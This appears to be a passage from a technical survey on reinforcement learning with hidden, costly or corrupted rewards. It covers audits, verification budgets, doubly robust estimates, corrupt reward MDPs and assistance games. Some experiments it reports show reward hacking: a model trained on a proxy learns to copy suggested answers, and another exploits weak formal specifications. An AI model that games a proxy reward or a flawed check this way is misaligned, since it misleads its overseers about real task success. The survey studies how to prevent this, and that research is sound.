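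The prediction can improve on the checked outcomes alone only if it distinguishes successes from failures. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) combines a simulator that takes little compute with one that takes much more. It shows that data from the first can multiply the estimate's variance by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two simulators' results. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 36% of its original value. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies the same idea directly to the updates that train a policy.

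### Checking during an episode or after it

Verification comes after an episode, so it can improve the agent's behavior only in later episodes. An audit reveals a hidden event during the episode, in time to change what the agent does next. Wang suggests that for a software agent, unit tests could serve as audits and an end-to-end test as the verifier.

In Wang's framework, the learner pays for every episode, audit and verification. It then delivers a policy with a certificate, a number that the policy's regret stays below with probability at least $1-\delta$. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the learner knows what data each would produce, the lowest expected cost of a certificate is, for small $\delta$, about

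$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Gamma}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the rate, per unit of cost, at which the learner can gather evidence against the worlds it needs to rule out. It doesn't have to identify the true world, only to exclude enough others that one policy is good enough in all those that remain.

Suppose the agent in the two-task example can buy readings, for 1 each, from the gauge that is right 60% of the time. A reading provides $0.2 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.081$ nats of evidence, so a certificate with $\delta = 0.01$ costs about $4.6/0.081 \approx 57$. If a regret of 50 is acceptable, the agent doesn't need to buy any readings, because alternating between the tasks gives a regret of 50 in both worlds.

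### Outcomes that depend on several hidden events

Wang's main result concerns decisions that depend on several hidden facts. The agent sees a series of reports, each +1 or −1, and then chooses between two actions. The product of $k$ hidden events, each also +1 or −1, determines the right action. In the simplest case, each event has one report as its cue. With two events, for example, it might be safe to open a door only if two sensors agree.

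Here $\gamma$ measures how reliable the cues are and is not a discount factor. Each cue predicts its event correctly with probability at least $(1+\gamma)/2$, which is 80% when $\gamma = 0.6$.

If every cue has reliability $\gamma$, an audit reply has a correlation of $\gamma$ with its cue. A verified outcome tells the learner only about the product of all $k$ cues, and its correlation with that product is $\gamma^k$. Looking at some of the cues doesn't help, because the others are equally likely to reverse the right action or leave it unchanged. Detecting a correlation of size $c$ takes on the order of $1/c^2$ observations, so the cost of finding the best policy is of order

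$$\gamma^{-2k}\ \text{from outcomes}, \qquad \gamma^{-2}\ \text{with audits}$$

For $\gamma = 0.6$ and $k = 4$, these are about 60 and 2.8, before accounting for prices and the number of reports to search.

Audits alone can't show whether a product of +1 means "open" or "keep closed". This is the earlier problem of two worlds with reversed outcomes, and the learner needs verification to solve it. One accurate check is enough in an episode where the learner has audited every event.

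Wang tested both approaches on simulated problems with 32 reports and $\gamma = 0.6$, at prices of 0.01 per episode, 0.1 per audit and 1 per verification. When the number of hidden events increased from one to four, the median number of episodes rose from 477 to 21,176 with learning from outcomes, but only from 478 to 598 with audits. With four events, learning from outcomes cost 87 times as much as using audits. The two approaches would have cost the same if an audit had been 8.9 times as expensive as a verification.

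Audits have this advantage only when the policy must be nearly optimal. As $k$ grows, even the best policy without audits does little better than chance, so an agent that acts at random has a regret of only $\gamma^k/2$. For any fixed tolerance, random actions are good enough once $k$ is large enough, and audits then lose their advantage.

Audits are also useful after training. With two events and $\gamma = 0.6$, an agent that remembers both cues succeeds with probability $\tfrac12(1 + 0.36) = 0.68$. If it can audit one event before acting, at a penalty of 0.05, its success probability minus the penalty is $\tfrac12(1+0.6) - 0.05 = 0.75$. Verification can't provide this gain, because the result arrives after the agent has acted.

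### Training the memory with audits

The simulated learners were given the kind of rule to look for. To test agents without this information, Wang trained neural networks with a memory in a simulated corridor. The agent sees the reports one at a time, mixed with irrelevant ones, and then travels to a fork where it has to choose. DORL-PPO verified 10% of training episodes and audited 25% after they ended. It used the doubly robust estimate as the reward and the audit replies to train the memory to predict the hidden events. A comparison method used the same estimate but used the whole budget for verification.

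With one hidden event, both methods learned the task. The table shows typical final regrets for the harder versions.

| Corridor task | With audits | Verified outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Two events | 0.000 | 0.320 |
| Three events | 0.066 | 0.256 |
| Two events, longer corridor | 0.003 | 0.320 |
| One audit allowed before acting | 0.035 | 0.250 |

The regrets in the last column are those of an agent that remembers nothing useful. Verifying every episode didn't help, though it cost about five to six times as much. Reinforcement learning itself was not the obstacle, because the same network also failed to learn from outcomes when Wang trained it simply to predict labels. It solved all ten versions of the basic two-event and three-event tasks from audit replies and none from outcomes.

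The results were less clear in a grid where the agent also had to find the cues. Audits helped on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. In one grid task where both methods had the same total budget, the method without audits had lower regret (0.114) than the method with audits (0.196).

Wang also gave the problem to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, as a written sensor log. Audits lowered its average regret by 0.21 with two events and 0.20 with three. With audits, it solved eight of ten problems in each case, up from two with two events and none with three. All these problems were artificial and had the structure that makes audits valuable, so the results don't show how often real tasks have that structure.

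### Five per cent verification in arithmetic training

A separate experiment tested verification without audits. The same language model solved arithmetic problems, each with a note that a classmate had suggested an answer. The suggestion was correct 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a model that predicted whether the answer was correct, and half was a bonus for repeating the suggestion.

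The language model's accuracy peaked at 0.82 when it was trained on the proxy alone, then fell to 0.32, by which time the model was copying nearly every suggestion. Wang compared several ways of adding verified answers.

| Reward | Answers verified | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Proxy, replaced by the outcome when verified | 5% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
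| Proxy, replaced by the outcome when verified | 20% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Verified answers only | 5% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Doubly robust, with the raw proxy | 5% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Doubly robust, with a corrected proxy | 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| True outcome | 100% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Using the proxy in place of missing verifications failed even when 20% of answers were verified. Discarding the unverified answers eventually worked almost as well as the doubly robust estimate, so the estimate's main benefit here was faster learning. The 5% verification rate excludes 4,096 verified answers used to build the proxy. With those included, the best doubly robust method used 5,384 verifications, about as many as training on verified answers alone at a 20% rate, and it still learned slightly faster. Each result is an average of three runs.

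### Choosing which outcomes to check

Wang shows that, for a fixed budget, the doubly robust estimate is most precise when the probability of a check is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. If the prediction is usually off by 0.4 for hard problems and 0.1 for easy ones, the learner should check hard problems four times as often. This made little difference in the arithmetic experiment, where average accuracy was 0.942 with the raw proxy and 0.938 with uniform checks.

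The choice of which answers to check mattered much more in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which adds true labels to training on majority votes. For each problem, the researchers compared the training signal from the majority answer with the signal from the correct one. Correcting the wrong votes where the two signals differed most prevented training from collapsing, but correcting randomly chosen wrong votes didn't. Random checks may have worked in the arithmetic experiment because the doubly robust estimate gives each correction extra weight to make up for unchecked answers, whereas here each label corrected only its own problem.

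The difference can't be calculated before someone supplies the correct answer, so the practical method, CARE, trains two small networks to predict it. One estimates whether the majority is right, and the other estimates how much a correction would matter. CARE requests labels where it expects the largest benefit and drops the other doubtful problems. With labels for 20% of problems, it came much closer to fully supervised training than training on majority votes did. But if the first network assigns high confidence to a wrong majority answer, CARE keeps the false label. *TraPO* (2025) instead starts with a given set of labelled questions and uses it to guide learning from unlabelled ones.

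*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) addresses a cheap verifier's confident errors in a system that accepts or rejects a model's answers. The system pays for a check whenever the verifier is unsure, and occasionally when it is confident. Without these occasional checks, a verifier that accepted too many wrong answers might never be corrected. The system divides each update by the probability of the check, as the doubly robust estimate does.

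Checking less often also delays any guarantee. In an experiment in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a system that checked every answer took about 70 rounds to certify that its error rate was acceptable. When it checked 10% of answers, it took about 705 rounds, so it needed roughly the same number of checks.

### When some bias is worth accepting

An unbiased estimate isn't always the most accurate one. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that with $n$ true labels, the variance of unbiased training updates generally can't fall below some $S/n$, however many proxy labels the learner adds. They therefore apply only part of the correction. If $a$ is the share applied and $B$ is the size of the proxy's bias, the remaining bias is $(1-a)B$. With unlimited proxy labels, the best share is

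$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

For $S = 1$, $B = 0.1$ and 50 true labels, the learner should apply a third of the correction. This reduces the mean squared error from 0.02 to about 0.007. With 1,000 true labels, it should apply 91% of the correction.

In one test, a reward model learned from comparisons, 1% with human labels and the rest with proxy labels that were wrong 20% of the time. It predicted people's choices with 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for an unbiased method and 64% for training on human labels alone. The method used for this model also did best in direct preference optimisation and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with true labels for 5% to 30% of the data.

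The wrong labels in the main tests were random, which is easier to handle than a bias a policy can exploit. The method also did better with proxies that had systematic biases, such as a preference for certain styles. But it gained five percentage points over human labels alone even when the proxy agreed with people only half the time, which is no better than chance. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from steadier training rather than from information in the proxy.

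Frankel and colleagues also identify a problem with GRPO, a common training method that divides the rewards for a group of answers by their spread. The correction fails if the learner combines proxy and true rewards before this division, so the learner has to process the two kinds of reward separately and then combine the results.

Other evidence suggests that the proxy sometimes needs no correction. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that errors in a proxy don't always harm this kind of training. *MemReward* (2026) used true rewards for 20% of its data, predicted the rest, and nearly matched the results of full labelling. Flipping half of the predictions at random lowered the average score by only about one point. Since predictions flipped half the time contain no information, most of the benefit of training must have come from the true rewards.

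### When the check itself is wrong

The doubly robust estimate uses the check's results to correct the proxy. If the check is consistently wrong in the same way, the policy learns to satisfy the check.

Random errors are manageable if their rate is known. Suppose a check reports success or failure and is wrong with probability $\eta$, which is less than ½. Wang replaces its result $Y^{\text{ver}}$ with

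$$\frac{Y^{\text{ver}} - \eta}{1 - 2\eta}$$

which equals the true outcome on average. With $\eta = 0.1$, a reported success counts as 1.125 and a reported failure as −0.125. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) describes related corrections for checks that make one kind of error more often than the other, and systems that use a second verifier to estimate the error rate or to recover correct answers that the first one rejected.

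A flawed definition of success is harder to correct because repeating the check gives the same wrong answer. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model learned to write programs that a computer could prove correct against a formal specification. The model initially earned 53.9% of the available reward on held-out problems. After the researchers kept only problems whose specifications were nontrivial and faithful to the task, a new training run reached 9.7%. The proofs were valid in both cases, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out much of what the program should do.

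## How the models translate into one another

Many of the settings described so far are special cases of one another, so a result for one often applies to another.

### Monitored problems as POMDPs

The most general of these models is a POMDP whose hidden part includes the reward function. To write a monitored MDP in this form, let the full state be

$$x_t = (s^e_t,\ s^m_t,\ R)$$

The environment state $s^e$ and the monitor state $s^m$ change as before, while the reward function $R$ stays fixed. The agent sees both states, the monitor reward and the monitor's report $\hat r$, which is a number or ⊥. It starts with a prior $b(R)$ and updates it after each report:

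$$b'(R) \ \propto\ b(R)\sum_r P(r \mid s^e, a^e, R)\; P(\hat r \mid r, s^m, a^m)$$

The last factor is the monitor function. If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities either, the hidden part includes them as well as $R$. In the two-task example with an unreliable monitor, $R$ has two possible values, and the agent assigns each a probability of one half until it sees a reward. Planning with this belief again leads the agent to stop paying when nine rounds are left.

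The formula also shows that ⊥ can be evidence about the reward. Suppose a task succeeds half the time, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the monitor shows every success but only half of the failures. ⊥ then always means failure. Two thirds of the rewards that the agent sees are successes, so a table of average observed rewards settles on 0.67 instead of the true mean of 0.5, even though every reward shown is correct. The convergence proof by Parisi and colleagues assumes that the averages approach the true means. When rewards are random, this also requires that the chance of the monitor showing a reward not depend on the reward's size.

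A separate model is still useful, partly because there are so many possible reward functions. The three-by-three grid has 36 combinations of cell and action. If each could have a reward of −10, 0 or 1, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ reward functions, and a general-purpose POMDP solver would need a probability for each. The reward table has only 36 entries, because the monitor doesn't affect the true reward in the separate model.

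Parisi and colleagues add that designers can change one part of the model and keep the other. For example, a robot might get new chores in the same house, or move to a house with no sensors. Designers can also specify whether the agent knows in advance how the monitor works. A monitored MDP can use the worst case instead of the prior over reward functions that a POMDP needs.

Parisi and colleagues use the term Mon-POMDP for problems where both the state and the reward can be hidden. Wang's setting is a Mon-POMDP in which an audit is a costly observation of the hidden state, and a verification is a monitor action that reveals the reward at the end of the episode.

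### Queries and experiments

A monitor that always shows the reward and never adds a reward or penalty gives an ordinary MDP. In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses at each step whether to ask for the reward, and each request carries a fixed penalty. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used this kind of monitor in the plant-watering room of *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, with a penalty of 0.2 per request. An agent that treated unseen rewards (⊥) as 0 learned to ask on every step. An agent that skipped unseen rewards asked only when it watered a plant. An agent with a learned reward model soon stopped asking and did better than both.

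Active reinforcement learning is also a special case of Kosoy's setting, as *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes. The latest reward becomes a hidden part of the state, and a query becomes a one-step experiment that reveals it. The penalty for querying is the reward lost during the experiment. Kosoy also allows experiments that take many steps or ruin what they measure.

Many monitored MDPs fit Kosoy's setting too. To estimate an unseen reward, the agent goes to a place where the monitor works, repeats the action there and reads the result. This works only if the agent can get there and the monitor eventually shows the reward. A reward that no experiment can reveal falls outside Kosoy's definition, but the theory of monitored MDPs still covers it, and the agent assumes it has its worst possible value.

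In their usual forms, neither monitored MDPs nor partial monitoring fully contains the other. Partial monitoring games have no states. A truthful monitor shows only the reward of the action just taken, whereas the "don't know" answer in the spam-filter game reveals what the other answers would have earned. Papers describe the relation differently: Parisi and colleagues present monitored MDPs as a partial monitoring problem with states added, while *Beyond Optimism* describes partial monitoring as an area that monitored MDPs encompass.

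### False readings and missing labels

A corrupt reward MDP is a monitored MDP whose monitor always shows a reward, but sometimes the wrong one. The monitor's state has to record where the agent is, because the error can depend on location, as when a sensor fails in the shower but works elsewhere. A monitor can be untruthful without changing which policies are optimal, for example by adding potential-based shaping to every reward.

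Like random labels, semi-supervised reinforcement learning as defined by Finn and colleagues can be expressed as a monitored MDP. The monitor is on in the labelled environments and off in the others, and the agent can't switch it. The agent therefore never sees some rewards, so the problem may be unsolvable by the earlier definition. Semi-supervised learning adds the assumption that rewards carry over between similar situations. According to Mohammedalamen and Bowling, success depends on how the agent represents the situation, how well its network generalises and how regular the rewards are.

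A similar assumption can expose false readings. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true reward changes gradually:

$$|R(x) - R(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states. On one of their grids, the true reward is 10 at the goal and falls to 6 at the far edges. Two corner cells are worth 6 but read 11. Their neighbours read 6 and 7, so the reading jumps by 4 or 5 in one step, when the most it should change is 1. The algorithm marks such cells as corrupt and replaces each reading with the lowest reward that the trusted cells allow. A standard agent went to a false corner and earned a true reward of 48. With the algorithm, the agent earned 64, as much as one trained on true rewards, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes.

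The assumption can also fail, as it did for the cacti in the plant-watering room. A test for sudden jumps might misclassify the correct penalty for watering a cactus as a sensor fault.

Mancuso and colleagues also note that one can interpret cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human preferences as corrupt reward MDPs. Under this interpretation, a reward inferred from a clumsy expert is another kind of false observation of the true reward.

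### Adding a person

Inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to a monitor that always returns ⊥, plus a second source of data. With the monitor alone, the problem is hopeless in the sense defined earlier. The agent's own history $h$ is equally probable under every reward function, so only the demonstrations $D$ change its beliefs:

$$p(R \mid h, D) \ \propto\ p(D \mid R)\, p(R)$$

A POMDP can include the demonstrator in the environment, so that the agent's ordinary observations include what the person does. Because the person pursues the reward, a different reward leads to different behaviour and therefore to different transitions. A POMDP allows this because its transitions may depend on the hidden $R$. A monitored MDP does not, because its rewards can be changed without changing its transitions.

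An assistance game becomes a POMDP for the robot in the same way, once the person's policy is fixed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's inference depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the action it sees. To interpret an action, the robot has to know what the person would have done if they had wanted something else.

### Feedback as a choice

Every method that learns from people needs a value for $p(D \mid R)$, the probability of the feedback given the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, obtain it from one formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat feedback as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$. A grounding function $\psi$ turns each option into a run, or a probability distribution over runs, so that the option has an expected return. The person then chooses in the usual Boltzmann-rational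 way:

$$P(c^* \mid R, \mathcal C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\psi(c^*)}[G(\tau)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\psi(c)}[G(\tau)]\big)}$$

In a comparison, the options are two runs and each stands for itself, so the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For an off switch, the options are to press it or not. Pressing stands for the run so far followed by standing still, and not pressing stands for the run that the robot had planned:

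$$P(\text{off} \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\text{stop})}}{e^{\beta G(\text{stop})} + e^{\beta G(\text{continue})}}$$

Suppose the agent in the two-task example is about to do one round of task B, standing still earns 0, and $\beta = 2$. In world $w_A$, continuing and standing still are both worth 0, so the person presses the switch half the time. In $w_B$, continuing is worth 1, so they press it 12% of the time. A press therefore gives odds of about 4.2 to 1 in favour of $w_A$, while a direct choice of A over B would give 7.4 to 1.

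These odds depend on the option set. Suppose the person could also have redirected the agent to task A. In each world, one option is now worth 1 (redirecting in $w_A$, leaving the agent alone in $w_B$) and the other two are worth 0. The probability of a press is about 11% in both worlds, so a press is no evidence for either world over the other. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer can easily get the option set wrong when nobody states it.

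The table gives other instances.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have shown | The run itself |
| Correction | Every push on the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot might receive | A random run that complies |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's run, or the run the person expected |
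| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | A random history that leads to that state |
| Reward function written by a designer | Every function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environments |

The state of a room is evidence of what people want because they have already acted there. If a carpet on the shortest route shows no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

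When several pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the agent multiplies their probabilities. It can also ask for whichever kind of feedback it expects to be most informative. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better later. The formula therefore accounts for the agent's choice of which feedback to request, but not for its influence on the answers. An agent using it would interpret the reply to a leading question as a free choice, even though the person would have said "A" whichever reward was true.

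The formula covers evaluators who see only part of a run. If the grounding of a log file is the evaluator's belief about what happened, the formula becomes the one Lang and colleagues use for partial observation.

$\beta$ accounts for random mistakes, and the last row of the table treats a badly written reward function as evidence about the true reward instead of as the true reward itself. The formula doesn't cover a person who consistently picks the worse option, or a broken sensor, whose readings aren't choices.

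### Learning first or learning while helping

Armstrong and colleagues observe that learning a reward function and maximising it are usually separate stages. In an assistance game, the agent does both at once and can plan for information it doesn't have yet. Learning the reward function first amounts to an assistance game in which the agent must treat its estimate as final once it starts maximising. If the model of the person is correct, this restriction can't raise the best achievable reward and may lower it.

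Suppose that before the 100 rounds of the two-task example, the agent has to pack tools for task A, tools for task B, or both sets at a penalty of 2. Right after it packs, its owner will say which task is valuable. An agent that treats its current estimate as final expects a reward of 50 with one set and 48 with both, so it packs one set. That set is the right one half the time, so the agent earns 50 on average. An agent that plans for the owner's answer packs both sets and earns 98.

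*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies games like this one, in which the agent learns nothing about its reward until a certain time and then learns all of it. In the solution, the agent weighs its expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. An agent that doesn't yet know what people want therefore has a reason to avoid changes it can't undo.

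Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games also remove the incentive for deception in RLHF, because the assistant tries to achieve the person's goal rather than get high ratings. This depends on an accurate model of the person, and examples by Emmons and colleagues show that even a perfectly cooperative assistant may hide information.

The main practical obstacle is computation. Earlier experiments had at most about ten possible reward functions, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* has about $10^{400}$. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for both players, in which the person rarely changes policy and the assistant adapts quickly. Learning the reward first is simpler, because designers can use standard algorithms and test the learned reward before an agent maximises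 it.

Most assistance games assume that the person knows the reward. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to discover it by trial and error, like the learner in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work. The robot sees the person's choices but not the resulting rewards. People who do better alone don't always do better with the robot's help, because the robot also needs choices that reveal what the person has seen.

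### Whether human feedback is always or never a visible reward

Parisi and colleagues (2024) distinguish monitored MDPs from methods with a human in the loop. They write that these methods typically either never have an environment reward, so all guidance comes from the person, or always have one, which the person supplements. Kazemipour and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about RLHF, but they classify the case where the person provides all the guidance as "always observable", whereas the earlier paper classifies it as "never".

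The two readings differ in whether human feedback is the reward or only evidence about it. In the standard method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent never sees the true reward but gets a predicted reward on every step. The claim fits this method under either reading, as long as the reading stays the same throughout.

Human feedback can let an agent see its true reward some of the time. The household robot that Parisi and colleagues use as their main example gets feedback from an owner who is sometimes out. Similarly, if an evaluator scores a random 5% of episodes, and the scores count as the true reward, the problem is a monitored MDP. Wang's arithmetic experiment had this structure, with true outcomes for 5% of answers, although checking arithmetic doesn't take a person.

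Kazemipour and colleagues make a stronger point about control. In a monitored MDP, the agent can learn when it is likely to see rewards and plan around that, for example by trying new actions while the owner is home. An RLHF system may choose which clips to show, but it normally doesn't plan around when an evaluator is available.

### Choosing a model

The right model for a new problem depends on what the agent would see differently if the true reward were different. If it would see no difference, the agent has only its prior. If someone can show it the actual reward, a monitored MDP is suitable, and active reinforcement learning is enough when every request reveals the reward and carries the same fixed penalty. If reward readings may be consistently wrong, the agent needs a model of the corruption and a second source of information, such as readings taken elsewhere or a few verified outcomes.

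If the evidence comes from people, the model has to include the options they had, what they could see and how they choose. An assistance game is worth the extra computation mainly when the agent will receive useful information after it starts work.

Real problems often combine these features. The household robot's owner is sometimes out, may be wrong about bleach, and also cleans the house in view of the robot. Modeling all of this would require many assumptions that nobody can check. A reasonable compromise is to include only the faults that could change which policy looks best. For example, a designer can leave out random rating errors that affect all tasks equally, but needs to include a sensor that always reads too high in one room.

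The table compares the settings under their usual assumptions.

| Setting | Who knows the reward | What the signal is about | Does the agent control it? | Can it be false? | What is identifiable | Performance criterion | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible rewards | The agent knows the rule but not all the facts | Facts that determine the reward | Yes, through experiments | Noisy, but right on average | Any reward that an experiment can estimate | Regret averaged over the prior | Posterior sampling with experiments |
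| Active reinforcement learning | Whoever answers queries | Reward of the current action | Yes, at a fixed price | No | Every reward the agent can reach | True reward minus query costs | Query while the answers are worth the price |
| Monitored MDP | The monitor | Reward of the current action | Partly | No, if the monitor is truthful | Every reward the monitor sometimes shows | True reward plus monitor reward, or its worst case | Reward model and directed exploration |
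| Corrupt reward MDP | Possibly no source the agent can trust | Reward of the current state, or of others if feedback is decoupled | Only by moving | Yes | Nothing in general, everything with enough independent readings | Worst-case regret | Cross-checking or quantilising |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The demonstrator | What the demonstrator prefers to do | No | Yes, if the model of the demonstrator is wrong | At best, the reward up to shaping and similar changes | True reward of the learned policy | Maximum-entropy or Bayesian IRL |
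| Assistance game | The person | What the person wants | Partly, through questions and actions | Yes, if the model of the person is wrong | Whatever the person's policy reveals | Shared true reward | POMDP planning |
| Human comparisons | The evaluator | Which of two runs is better | Partly, through the runs it produces | Yes, if the evaluator misses something | Returns up to a constant, if $\beta$ is known | True return | Bradley–Terry reward model, then reinforcement learning |
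| Semi-supervised rewards | Whoever supplies the labels | Reward in labelled situations | Usually not | Pseudo-labels can be | Labelled rewards, and others only by generalisation | True reward in all situations | Reward model or S3G |
| Proxy with verified outcomes | The verifier | Apparent success, and sometimes the true outcome | Yes, by choosing what to check | The proxy can, and so can a flawed check | Average true outcome of each policy it tries | Regret, given the cost of the evidence | Doubly robust estimate |
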